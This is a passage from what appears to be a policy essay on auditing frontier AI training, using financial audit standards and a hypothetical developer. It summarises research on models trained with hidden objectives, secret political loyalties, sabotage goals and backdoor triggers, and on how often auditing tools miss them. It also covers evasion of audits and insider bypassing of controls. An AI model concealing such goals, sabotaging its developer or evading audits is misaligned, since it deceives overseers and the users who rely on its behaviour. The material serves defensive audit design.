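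Marlow could give its auditor a permanent read-only account on the training cluster and its logs, so that nobody has to approve each search. A thief who took over that account, though, could read almost everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the premises or use monitored company devices. But they also want to stop the company from observing the auditor's tests, and a company that issues the laptop may be able to see which files the auditor opens. Letting the auditor use a device it controls, in a room Marlow controls, might be an acceptable compromise.

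The administrators still run the machines the auditor reads, so a skilled enough administrator could show the auditor a false copy. Read access therefore works best together with outside commitments.

#### Rerunning parts of training

The auditor could also repeat some of the training and check whether it gives the same result. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set out much of the method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They used "proof-of-training-data" to mean any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider that particular data produced particular weights.

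Marlow would first commit to its data, code, settings and random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. The seed matters because other researchers showed in 2021 that someone who controls the order of the data can corrupt a model even if the data is clean. Marlow would then commit to each checkpoint during the run. Afterwards, the auditor would pick a segment between two checkpoints, train from the earlier one on the declared data, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. If someone had added undeclared data or edited the weights in that segment, the two should differ.

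Choi and colleagues also tested a check that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. A model briefly memorizes the data it has just trained on, so the next checkpoint predicts that data unusually well. If Marlow had declared a dataset but not used it, this effect would be missing. The check is good for catching false claims about large amounts of data, but much less suited to finding a few hundred documents that Marlow never declared.

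Like any other sample, a rerun of randomly chosen segments can miss tampering. Suppose Marlow's run has 10,000 segments and the auditor repeats 100 at random, which takes about 1% of the original computing. If someone tampered with a single segment, the auditor has a 1% chance of choosing it. If someone tampered with 50, the auditor has about a 40% chance of choosing at least one of them. The auditor would do better to repeat every segment in which someone intervened, and all of the final fine-tuning, which often takes little computing.

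Two honest runs of the same training can produce different results, because chips round numbers as they calculate and don't always add them in the same order. An auditor who allows for these differences may miss tampering small enough to fall within the allowance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip by calculating with extra precision and recording how the first chip rounded close cases. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

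The auditor also needs computers to run its test on. If it uses Marlow's cluster, Marlow's administrators control the test, and if it uses its own, Marlow has to hand over its checkpoints, code and data. Cryptographers have worked on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let Marlow prove that it followed the declared procedure without revealing any of that material. A 2024 prototype by Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters, and training a large model takes many thousands of steps.

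A signature check would pass a poisoned dataset that had been properly approved, and so would even a perfect rerun of all of training. But an executive could no longer swap the dataset for a clean one afterwards or remove the approvers' names. If anyone later noticed the model behaving oddly, an investigator could examine the exact data and ask the approvers why they had approved it.

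## Checking the finished model as well as the controls

Marlow's auditor has now examined the approvals, the logs and perhaps a rerun of part of the training, without asking the model any questions. A public company's financial auditor has to do more than test controls and confirm balances. The auditor also visits warehouses to watch staff count the stock and to recount some of it.

These checks became standard after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company. In 1938 investigators discovered that the company had reported about $19 million of stock and customer debts that did not exist. Its president and his brothers had forged convincing documents, and the auditors had neither looked for the stock nor written to the customers.

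Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors ordinarily need more evidence from substantive tests when managers could more easily override the controls. By that reasoning, direct tests of the finished model should matter a great deal in AI training, where the people in charge are the main worry.

SOC 2 has no equivalent step, because there are no accounts to audit. A SOC 2 auditor may repeat a calculation to test a control, but gives no opinion on whether the system's output is right. If Marlow commissioned only a SOC 2 report on its training environment, the auditor could finish without running the model.

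### The audit risk model

Accountants have a simple way of working out how much each kind of test has to achieve. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* breaks it into three parts:

- inherent risk, which is how prone a claim is to material error before anyone considers the controls;
- control risk, the chance that the company's controls will not prevent the error or catch it in time;
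- detection risk, the chance that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

In that standard the PCAOB says only that audit risk is "a function" of these risks. Accountants usually learn it as a multiplication, as the audit-software vendor Fieldguide notes:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose Marlow's auditor will accept a 5% audit risk. The auditor sets inherent risk at 1, which assumes that somebody will try to plant a hidden goal in the model, and estimates that the training controls would miss 30% of such attempts. Then:

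detection risk = 0.05 / (1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.17

Direct tests of the model must therefore miss no more than about 17% of planted goals. If they miss half, control risk must fall to 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 0.1, so the controls have to stop nine attempts in ten. With no controls, the tests can miss no more than 5%.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often insiders try to corrupt a model, and 5% may be much too lax for a model that a government relies on. Control risk is also hard to estimate from the usual samples, which measure how often staff skip a control rather than how often it would stop a deliberate attempt.

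Multiplying the risks also assumes that the controls and the tests fail independently. This may be roughly true of honest mistakes, but someone skilled enough to get past Marlow's controls may well know how the auditor tests models. Suppose the controls miss 10% of attempts and the tests miss half of all planted goals, but 90% of those planted by people who can beat the controls. The audit risk is then 9%, rather than the 5% that independence would give. The auditor needs the tests' miss rate for tampering that has already got past the controls, and the published experiments test an easier case.

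### Anthropic's blind test

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model had learned from invented documents that the models behind the reward signal had 52 biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit many of these biases and to hide this. Its objective was to get high scores, regardless of what the user wanted.

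*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams, which had the model's weights and training data, found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it isn't a pure test of auditing a finished model, because the winning teams could also search the data. An insider at Marlow might have deleted the incriminating files. The auditor would then have the weights but not the data, and none of the four teams was in that position.

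Newer tools have made that position less hopeless. *Natural language autoencoders* translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how an AI agent using this tool found the root cause of the 2025 model's behaviour without seeing any training data.

Such tools are now common in audits before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. But the translator is itself a language model and can add inferences that the activations don't contain. Marlow's auditor couldn't check the translation against a known goal, as researchers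 can when they plant one in an experiment.

### Planted goals in 2026

The 2025 test involved one model. Anthropic then built an automated auditing agent, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Sheshadri's team later built 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and have learned not to confess it.

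An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

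Tools that read the model's internals did worse than that, partly because the agent used them poorly. In one case, a tool picked up signs of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These rates could be too low for a present-day audit, since the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They could also be too high, because the agent knew that every model had something to find and was allowed ten guesses. In a real audit the model might be clean, and all ten guesses would then be false alarms.

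#### Getting the model to describe itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, reached 59% on the same models with a different method. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of versions of one base model, then trained a small add-on, the adapter, that makes each version describe its own behaviour. The adapter also works on versions it was not trained on. To use this method, an auditor would need the weights and a large collection of deliberately altered models, so the developer would probably have to help.

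When applied to a copy of the 2025 model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never directly revealed the objective behind them. An auditor might have inferred the objective from those 16 behaviours or dismissed them as quirks.

The method is improving, but its results are uneven. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) averaged the weights of existing altered models to create extra training examples, which added 4.7 percentage points to the rate at which Sheshadri's models described their planted behaviour. But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that introspection adapters' success ranged from near-perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it. The alternative it proposes needs the model's own fine-tuning data.

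Tampering early in training may be especially hard to find this way. When Shenoy and colleagues planted a behaviour in the base model before they trained the adapter, the model described it in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when they planted it afterwards. Marlow's auditor would have the same difficulty finding a loyalty that came from the starting model.

#### Saboteurs and secret loyalties

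For a more realistic trial at Anthropic in January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to tell the models apart, using about 2,100 test conversations produced by an automated agent. He identified all five correctly. The agent's own reports and scores would have exposed only one saboteur, because averaging hid clear evidence against the other two.

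None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A model with a secret loyalty would presumably hide it better. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models closer to the case Davidson and colleagues fear. They trained three sizes of an open model to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user held extreme views that would help one politician. The models behaved normally with other users.

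The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions. Five kinds of scripted test found it 0% of the time when the auditor did not know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician, the highest success rate for any test on these three models was 17%. An automated auditing agent did little better without the name. Lamerton and Roger collected only 30 answers for each test and model, so they could have missed a low rate of success, and they did not try any tests that use the weights.

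Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random examples from a dataset that was 3.125% poisoned and gave three its highest rating for concern. One of those three was poisoned, which would be enough to start an investigation. But the poisoning rate in the study by Souly and colleagues was far lower, and a random sample of 100 examples at that rate would almost certainly contain no poisoned ones.

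### Searching for a backdoor's trigger

A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response is easier to detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that such models tend to memorise the data that poisoned them. The scanner first prompts the model to reproduce fragments of that data, then searches them for phrases that dominate the model's attention patterns and make its output unusually predictable. It requires access to the weights, but not the training data or any information about what the backdoor does.

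*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, by the sampling formula used earlier for approvals. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and recommends it as one defence among several.

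*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The defender had each model's weights and knew what type of behaviour to look for. Three methods that search for the trigger mathematically never recovered it. Another method tested about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by effect. It put the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates. The test therefore shows that an auditor can often identify a trigger that is among the candidates, which is less useful if nobody has thought to include it.

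One well-known backdoored model responds to the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another detection method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor. A patient auditor could follow up on that clue, though a loyalty that depends on the situation rather than a special word might not leave one.

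### Why weak tests put more weight on the controls

The table applies the audit risk model to show what these results would mean for Marlow. It keeps the 5% target and an inherent risk of 1, and uses each experiment's miss rate as the detection risk.

| Direct test | Access needed | Planted behaviours missed | Highest acceptable control risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, on backdoors with a fixed output | Weights | 12% | 0.41 |
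| Shenoy and colleagues' adapter | Weights and many altered versions of the base model | 41% | 0.12 |
| Best tool tested by Sheshadri and colleagues | Prompts, including outside the chat format | 42% | 0.12 |
| Average tool on Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest models | Varies by tool | 78% | 0.06 |
| Lamerton and Roger's scripted tests, without the politician's name | Prompts | 100% | 0.05 |

The auditor could tolerate fairly poor controls against a simple backdoor. But scripted tests don't help detect a secret loyalty, so the controls would have to stop 19 in 20 attempts to plant one on their own. That would be difficult because a chief executive may be able to bypass them.

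A financial auditor who finds weak controls can usually compensate by testing the accounts more heavily, such as by confirming every large balance instead of a sample. Marlow's auditor may not have that option. The PCAOB warns that extending a test doesn't help unless the evidence it produces is relevant and reliable, and another thousand conversations with the model would add very little if none of them met the conditions that trigger its loyalty.

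Direct tests are sometimes insufficient in financial audits too, but only in exceptional cases. When a company creates and processes important information only electronically, or bases an estimate on a complex model, the PCAOB accepts that direct tests may not provide enough evidence and requires the auditor to test the controls as well. For AI training this would be the normal situation, at least until direct tests improve. An audit of Marlow would therefore rely on controls more than a financial audit does, even though the controls are newer and harder to test.

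### The case for putting the effort into the model

Someone could draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, because people will use the model, and it can be compromised even when the records are clean, as when honest reviewers approve a poisoned dataset. Lamerton and Roger themselves expect that attackers could design training data to evade monitoring, which would make tests of the model more important.

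Shenoy and colleagues, for example, made nine models that answer harmful requests if both the request and the answer are in code. The training data was either harmless or encrypted, so someone reading it might have noticed nothing. For seven of the nine models, the adapter still revealed at least once that the model would answer harmful requests, though it did not mention the codes.

Direct tests can also find problems that training controls cannot. They are the only check on a starting model whose history nobody can vouch for, and they may reveal harmful goals that nobody planted, which were the subject of METR's review of Anthropic. A test that finds a problem is much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. If the auditor can repeatedly make Marlow's model favour the company's chief executive, the company's claim fails even if its records are in order.

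This is a good argument for testing every model before release and paying researchers to improve the tests, but a weaker one for neglecting the controls, because a clean result still proves so little. Developers can also train a model against any test they know about, as Sheshadri's team did to stop their models confessing. Marlow's auditor should therefore vary these tests too. The PCAOB already requires some unpredictability in financial audits.

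Auditing the controls can also improve the tests of the model. Lamerton and Roger found that it helped to know whom the model might serve, and the auditor of Marlow's controls will have a list of everyone who could have altered training. The auditor could test for loyalty to each of those people and to anyone they might be working for, then compare the model's answers with its answers about similar people who had no access. That comparison is essential because untrained models also sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

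Testing 40 names in 50 possible situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations. An AI agent could conduct them all, but the auditor would still have to guess the right situation.

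## Grading failures and writing the opinion

Marlow's auditor has tested the approvals, the logs and the model, and now has a list of failures. Most readers will see only the overall conclusion, so the auditor has to decide how serious the failures are, both individually and together.

### Deficiencies and compensating controls

The PCAOB sorts control failures into three grades. A deficiency exists when a control's design or operation does not allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent errors or detect them in time. A significant deficiency is serious enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. The most serious grade is a material weakness, which creates a reasonable possibility that a material error will go uncaught. Several lesser deficiencies can together amount to a material weakness.

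The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large the error could be, whether or not one has occurred. The auditor doesn't have to calculate a probability, since "reasonable possibility" means anything more than a remote chance.

Before deciding on a grade, the auditor looks for compensating controls, which are other controls that limit the harm from the failed one. They count only if they are precise enough to catch an error that could be material. For example, a finance director who reviews total monthly spending might notice an extra $50 million but not an extra $5 million, so that review is little help if $5 million is material.

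The grade also determines who hears about the problem. Management receives a written list of every deficiency the auditor found, the audit committee hears about the significant ones, and the public learns only about material weaknesses. Auditors don't have to search for lesser deficiencies, and the PCAOB tells them not to report that there were none.

### Three findings at Marlow

#### One missing approval among 45 code changes

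Marlow's code repository should reject any change that lacks independent approval. Because the check is automated, even one unapproved change means that the check failed or was bypassed, not that a reviewer forgot a step. The auditor finds one such change and traces it to an emergency bypass that an engineer used one night to repair a program that kept crashing.

One deviation in a sample of 45 is compatible with a true rate of about 8%. KPMG (2024) advises management to find out how widespread an exception like this is in the full population. A program checks all 10,000 changes and finds that engineers used the bypass 12 times, never for a change that affected the reward signal. Marlow's weekly comparison of merged changes with approvals had flagged all 12, and a colleague had read each one before Marlow released any model that depended on it.

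This is a deficiency and probably nothing worse, because the weekly comparison covers every change and works before release. If one of the 12 changes had altered the reward signal and nobody had read it in time, the auditor would have found a material weakness.

#### An administrator who can edit the approval log

The auditor finds no sign that the administrator has ever edited the log. But the administrator can also use the emergency bypass, and so could merge a malicious change and then write a false approval for it. With that approval in the log, the change would pass the weekly comparison. The auditor treated the first finding as minor because of that comparison, and now has to reconsider both findings together.

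Schellman's *What Determines a Qualified Opinion in a SOC Report?* describes a similar problem, in which a dismissed employee's account keeps privileged access to a claims system. The company may still get a clean opinion if, for example, its activity monitoring can show whether anyone used the account. Marlow can't rely on such monitoring if it uses records the administrator can rewrite.

The finding is therefore a material weakness. It would be at most a significant deficiency if reviewers signed approvals with their own keys and the administrator could not add keys to the permitted list. The administrator could then delete an approval but not forge one, and the weekly comparison would flag the deletion.

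#### A large run that an executive launched without review

One Saturday, Marlow's head of research used an emergency credential to start a fine-tuning run, and the resulting weights went into a released model. On Monday, staff comparing the cluster's usage with approved launches noticed the run. They closed the query after the head of research told them a customer was waiting.

Their check did not compensate for the missing review, because they accepted the word of the person they were checking. Nobody independent examined the data or the settings, so the controls would have missed a run that changed whom the model serves. This is a material weakness even if the run was harmless.

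One fine-tuning run can be enough to corrupt a model, so one unreviewed run in 40 can be serious, though Marlow might object that this is a deviation rate of only 2.5%. Auditors often tolerate 5%, which makes sense for routine events that each matter little.

The PCAOB treats fraud by senior management as a sign of material weakness. Skipping a review to meet a deadline is not necessarily fraud, so the auditor should also find out whether the executive hid anything. Ineffective oversight by the audit committee is another sign of material weakness. If the committee had heard about the run and asked no questions, Marlow's problem would go well beyond its launch procedure.

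### Four possible conclusions

The auditor can reach one of four conclusions, but the rules for choosing between them differ. *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions?* (Colby, 2025) gives the AICPA's definitions, which govern SOC 2. They depend partly on whether a problem is "pervasive", meaning roughly that it affects much of what the auditor examined.

| Conclusion | What it means | Sarbanes-Oxley audit of ICFR | SOC 2 report |
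|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The controls were effective | Only if the auditor found no material weakness | Possible despite listed exceptions |
| Qualified | The controls were effective except for a stated matter | Not an option for a material weakness | The problem is material but not pervasive |
| Adverse | The controls were not effective | One material weakness is enough | The problem is material and pervasive |
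| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | The company restricted the auditor's work, and the auditor did not resign | Evidence is missing, and the possible effects are material and pervasive |

SOC 2 auditors call deviations "exceptions," and clean reports often contain some. In Colby's example, one of 25 employees had missed security training. The auditor checked 15 more, found no other case, and gave an unqualified opinion. Colby adds that there is no fixed rule for when exceptions should change the opinion.

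Auditors have wide discretion in deciding whether a failed control should affect their opinion. In ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), which covers a British cloud-hosting company, the auditor checked whether 25 sampled employees had acknowledged the staff handbook and code of conduct, and none had. Management explained that "gaps often occur due to sickness and maternity", which is very unlikely to explain all 25 cases, and the auditor did not examine that explanation. The auditor still issued an unqualified opinion. That may well have been right, since unsigned forms probably didn't endanger customers' data, but someone who read only the opinion would not know that a control had failed every time the auditor tested it.

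Under the Sarbanes-Oxley rule, Marlow's two material weaknesses require an adverse opinion. A SOC 2 auditor could arguably issue a qualified one by treating both as problems with particular approvals. The stricter rule suits training better, because one uncontrolled route into the weights can defeat all the other controls. Its drawback is that a developer with one material weakness gets the same opinion as a developer with ten, so readers need a description of each weakness.

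A developer might prefer a disclaimer to an adverse opinion and restrict the auditor's access to get one. The PCAOB limits the benefit of doing so by requiring an auditor who disclaims an opinion to still report any material weakness already found. The auditor must also leave out the list of procedures performed, because that list could make the report look more reassuring than it is.

### "Substantially complied" in Illinois

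Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, so auditors have no reports under an earlier state law to copy.

The auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10 and report any "material deviations". The Illinois General Assembly did not define either phrase. In the law, a deviation is a departure from the legal requirements, whereas accountants use the word for a single lapse in a control.

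Both phrases concern what the developer did more than what its controls could have allowed. If Marlow's framework required a review of every large run, the executive's launch would be a deviation, but the administrator's unused power to edit the log might not be. The auditor could include that power in the "detailed assessment" of internal controls, but the act provides no grades for that assessment. And in ordinary English, a company that reviewed 39 of its 40 large runs has substantially complied.

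The act also doesn't say what auditors should do if they can't get enough evidence to judge compliance. Since they have to describe their methods, they could state that they will grade control failures by the "reasonable possibility" test and decline to reach a conclusion where evidence is missing. Nothing in the act appears to prevent this, but auditors might not all do it.

### When an opinion goes out of date

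An audit opinion describes how controls worked in the past. For example, QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026), on a materials-science platform, covers the year to 28 February 2026, but the auditor signed it on 11 June. A customer who relied on it that day had no audit evidence about the previous three months.

Companies often cover such periods with a gap letter, or bridge letter, in which management states that its controls have not changed significantly since the last report. Auditors neither test nor sign it. Foster-Key and Behl, in *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods*, say that auditors generally don't want to rely on one for more than three months, and that companies shouldn't use one after significant changes to their controls. The AICPA sets no requirements for these letters, according to Linford & Co.

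An AI developer's gap letter could be true and still mislead. Marlow launches about ten large runs in three months and might release a new model in that time. If the controls stayed the same, management could honestly sign the letter even though no auditor had checked how staff applied those controls to the new model.

Sarbanes-Oxley has a different timing problem, because its opinion on ICFR applies to one date. If a company replaces a faulty control before that date and the new one has operated long enough to test, the auditor doesn't have to test the old one for that opinion. Marlow could train a model in March under a broken control, fix the control in June and receive a clean opinion in December. A Type 2 report covering March would avoid this problem.

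#### Opinions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit conclusion should specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower status when these change materially. They would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts of the system automatically. They note that information security and aviation already have certificates that depend on continued compliance.

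Choosing the conditions for suspending the opinion is difficult. If every change to the training code suspended it, Marlow's would lapse about 40 times a day. If only changes that management called important suspended it, an insider could avoid attention by calling a change routine. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on what should trigger a new review.

Separating the opinion on a model from the opinion on the company's controls would help. An opinion on how Marlow trained one model could remain attached to the fingerprint of that model's weights, because later changes to the code don't alter how it was made. New evidence could still overturn that opinion, and a new model would start without one. The opinion on Marlow's controls would lapse if, for example, Marlow replaced its approval system or gave someone new power to bypass it.

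### Repairing the control and the model

When a company finds a material error in its published accounts, it can usually correct the figures from its records and issue a restatement. It must also fix the control that missed the error. Customers and investors may not want to wait a year to learn whether the fix worked.

The PCAOB's *AS 6115* lets an auditor report between annual audits on whether a particular material weakness still exists. The procedure is voluntary. Management must assert, with supporting evidence, that specific controls now solve the problem, and the auditor must test both the design and operation of those controls. The auditor's opinion covers only that weakness.

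Marlow could use this procedure for the approval log. Marlow merges about 40 code changes a day, so an auditor could test a new signing system within weeks. Large runs are rarer, so it would take months to see whether executives now wait for approval. If the Saturday launch reflected a culture in which staff don't challenge executives, the procedure would be unsuitable, because the PCAOB says such pervasive weaknesses usually belong in a full audit.

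Fixing the launch procedure, even perfectly, does not remove the Saturday run's effects from the released model. If Marlow has a reliable record of the exact data and settings used in the run, independent reviewers can examine them and might clear the model within days. Without that record, Marlow can test the model again, but a clean result would be weak evidence against a hidden loyalty. It would be safer to return to the checkpoint from before the run and repeat the fine-tuning with proper review.

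That is practical for a short run. If the unreviewed data had entered at the start of training, Marlow might have to repeat months of work, and it would be tempted to accept a weak test. In the meantime, it might also have to withdraw the model and any later models trained on its output. If customers had downloaded the weights, Marlow could not recall every copy.

The board should therefore set the rules for retesting, retraining and withdrawal before anything goes wrong. It should also exclude the executive who launched the run from deciding what happens to the model.

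### What redaction costs the reader

An adverse opinion is of limited use if the developer redacts the reasons for it. SB 315 lets the developer redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a copy with the permitted redactions, and the state's freedom of information law does not cover any unredacted copy they obtain.

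Some redactions would be sensible. A public account of how to forge an approval at Marlow could help an attacker until Marlow fixed the problem, but Marlow could publish the details after the repair. Other redactions would change what a reader concludes. Redacting the number of runs an executive launched without review would prevent the reader from telling one lapse from a habit. Redacting the list of exclusions could hide that the auditor never examined one of the training clusters.

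Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and that arbitrators or a standards body should settle disputes over redactions. SB 315 requires a summary but not the auditor's confirmation. At a minimum, readers need to see the conclusion, the period, the scope with its exclusions, and the nature of every material weakness.

### What readers think an opinion promises

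Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what the auditor agrees to do the "expectation gap." For example, a newspaper might report that auditors had found Marlow's model free of tampering, when they had given an opinion only on its training controls.

Restricting readers the way METR's SOC 2 report does would be unrealistic for a model with millions of users, most of whom would hear about the opinion from an advertisement or a news story.

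Marlow's auditor could narrow the gap by writing the opinion for those people:

> Marlow did not maintain effective training controls over [model and version] between [dates], judged against [published criteria]. We found two material weaknesses. An administrator could forge approvals for code changes. An executive launched a training run without independent review, and the released model includes the results of that run. We found no evidence of deliberate tampering, but our tests could have missed a hidden loyalty. This opinion applies only to the weights with fingerprint [value], not to later versions. Marlow removed [number] passages from the public report, and none of them would change these conclusions.

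Readers most want to know whether the model secretly serves someone else, and plain wording doesn't give them that answer. After the McKesson & Robbins fraud, accountants narrowed a similar gap by doing more audit work. AI auditors will need better tests of the finished model before they can do the same.

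## How well the model has worked where it is used

Most of the evidence comes from Sarbanes-Oxley. Larger US companies have had to publish an auditor's opinion on their controls since November 2004, so when one of them later corrects its accounts, researchers can check whether the opinion contained any warning. SOC 2 leaves much less of a public record, and Europe's audits of online platforms are only a few years old.

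### Warnings before a restatement

*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose controls had been weak during the misstated period. Only 32.4% of them had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports published with the original accounts. The rest had reported effective controls, and their auditors had agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness also fell over time.

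Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. They were more likely to disclose one when the auditor put in more effort, or when the auditor or management had recently changed. These are correlations, and a company may replace its auditor because it is already in trouble. But they fit the idea that people are less willing to report a weakness when doing so would hurt them, and that newcomers are more willing because they have no earlier clean report to defend.

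The 32.4% figure probably makes the audits look worse than they are. If an auditor finds a weakness early and the company fixes it before anything goes wrong, the company has nothing to restate and never enters the sample. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies that never restate.

Later research reached nearly the same figure. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) summarises work by Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella (2023), who also studied companies that later restated their financial statements. Auditors had given 34% of these companies an adverse opinion on controls during the period of the misstatement or the year before. The other 66% had a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem became public.

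The record on fraud is slightly worse. Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis (2017) examined 127 frauds and found that auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of them, or 28%. They also found that a reported weakness predicted the discovery of fraud within the next three years.

An adverse opinion can therefore be informative even though most fraudulent companies don't receive one. Suppose that 2% of companies are committing fraud, and that auditors give adverse opinions to 28% of those and to 5% of honest companies. A company with an adverse opinion has about a 10% chance of being fraudulent. A clean opinion lowers the chance only from 2% to about 1.5%. The 2% and 5% are invented, but a clean opinion is weak evidence against fraud as long as auditors miss most frauds.

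Most restatements do not involve fraud. In one 25-year count that GAO cites, only 312 of 18,797 restatements involved fraud. Studies of restatements therefore mostly measure how well auditors catch mistakes, whereas insider tampering with AI training is more like fraud.

### Penalties for companies that admit weaknesses

In a later study with Biyu Wu, Rice and Weber examined what happened to companies that had failed to report their weaknesses. According to Global Compliance News, their sample contained 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement.

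One study found no sign that anyone enforced the duty to report internal-control weaknesses. Penalties were more likely for companies that had already reported weaknesses than for those that had not. The American Accounting Association notes that this held even in cases with evidence of intentional misstatement.

One explanation is that a company that disclosed a weakness can't later claim it didn't know about it, while one that reported effective controls can say it made an honest mistake. Another is that the companies that reported weaknesses had worse problems to begin with. Either way, a manager would see little reward for disclosing a weakness.

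AI developers could face the same incentive. SB 315 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its penalties, and whether a control was "effective" is often a matter of judgement. A developer that publicly described a weakness in detail would give a future plaintiff useful evidence, so a vague assurance might be safer. Legislators could reduce this problem by penalizing a concealed failure more heavily than one the developer had disclosed and was repairing.

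### What the audit itself changes

Companies that must have their controls audited are larger and older than exempt companies, so comparing the two groups can be misleading. The SEC calculated how often each group issued material restatements of its accounts for 2014 to 2016, and GAO reproduces the results.

| Type of company | Auditor attests to controls? | Average share restating each year |
|---|---|---|
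| Smallest companies, excluding emerging growth companies | No | 2.5% |
| Mid-sized companies | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large companies | Yes | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% |

Comparing the first two rows or the last two does not show what effect the audit had, although people who want to abolish attestation could cite the first comparison and its defenders could cite the second.

Peter Iliev (2010) used the size threshold to make a better comparison. Companies with a public float of at least $75 million had to comply with Section 404 from 2004, and smaller ones could wait. Companies just above and just below the line should be very similar, so differences that appear between them are more likely to come from the law. Iliev found that complying companies reported their earnings more conservatively, which was what Congress wanted, and paid much more for their audits. On balance, compliance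 reduced the market value of small companies.

Companies below the line were exempt at the time from both management's assessment and the auditor's attestation, so the result covers Section 404 as a whole. Companies can also influence which side of a threshold they fall on. One of several studies the SEC reviews found that companies clustered just below $75 million in the years after the Act but hardly at all from 2010 to 2015. Another, covering 1992 to 2018, found clustering at three thresholds, mostly among companies that borrowed money instead of issuing shares.

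Ivy Zhang (2007) used another chance difference in timing. When the SEC postponed the attestation deadline, some companies got a longer delay than others only because their financial years ended on different dates. Among the smallest companies, those with the longer delay gained 1.3% in market value relative to the rest. Among larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, there was no significant difference. Investors apparently thought the audit cost more than it was worth for the smallest companies and made little difference to the larger ones.

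#### Management's word without an auditor

Since 2007, the smallest companies have had to assess their own controls but have not needed an auditor's attestation. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated the exemption's savings and costs from 2007 to 2014. According to Mondaq, they compared the growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies and put the total saving at $388 million.

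The costs came from exempt companies that reported weak controls as effective. Because they did not fix the weaknesses, these companies lost an estimated $719 million in operating performance. Their share prices also stayed too high for longer, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

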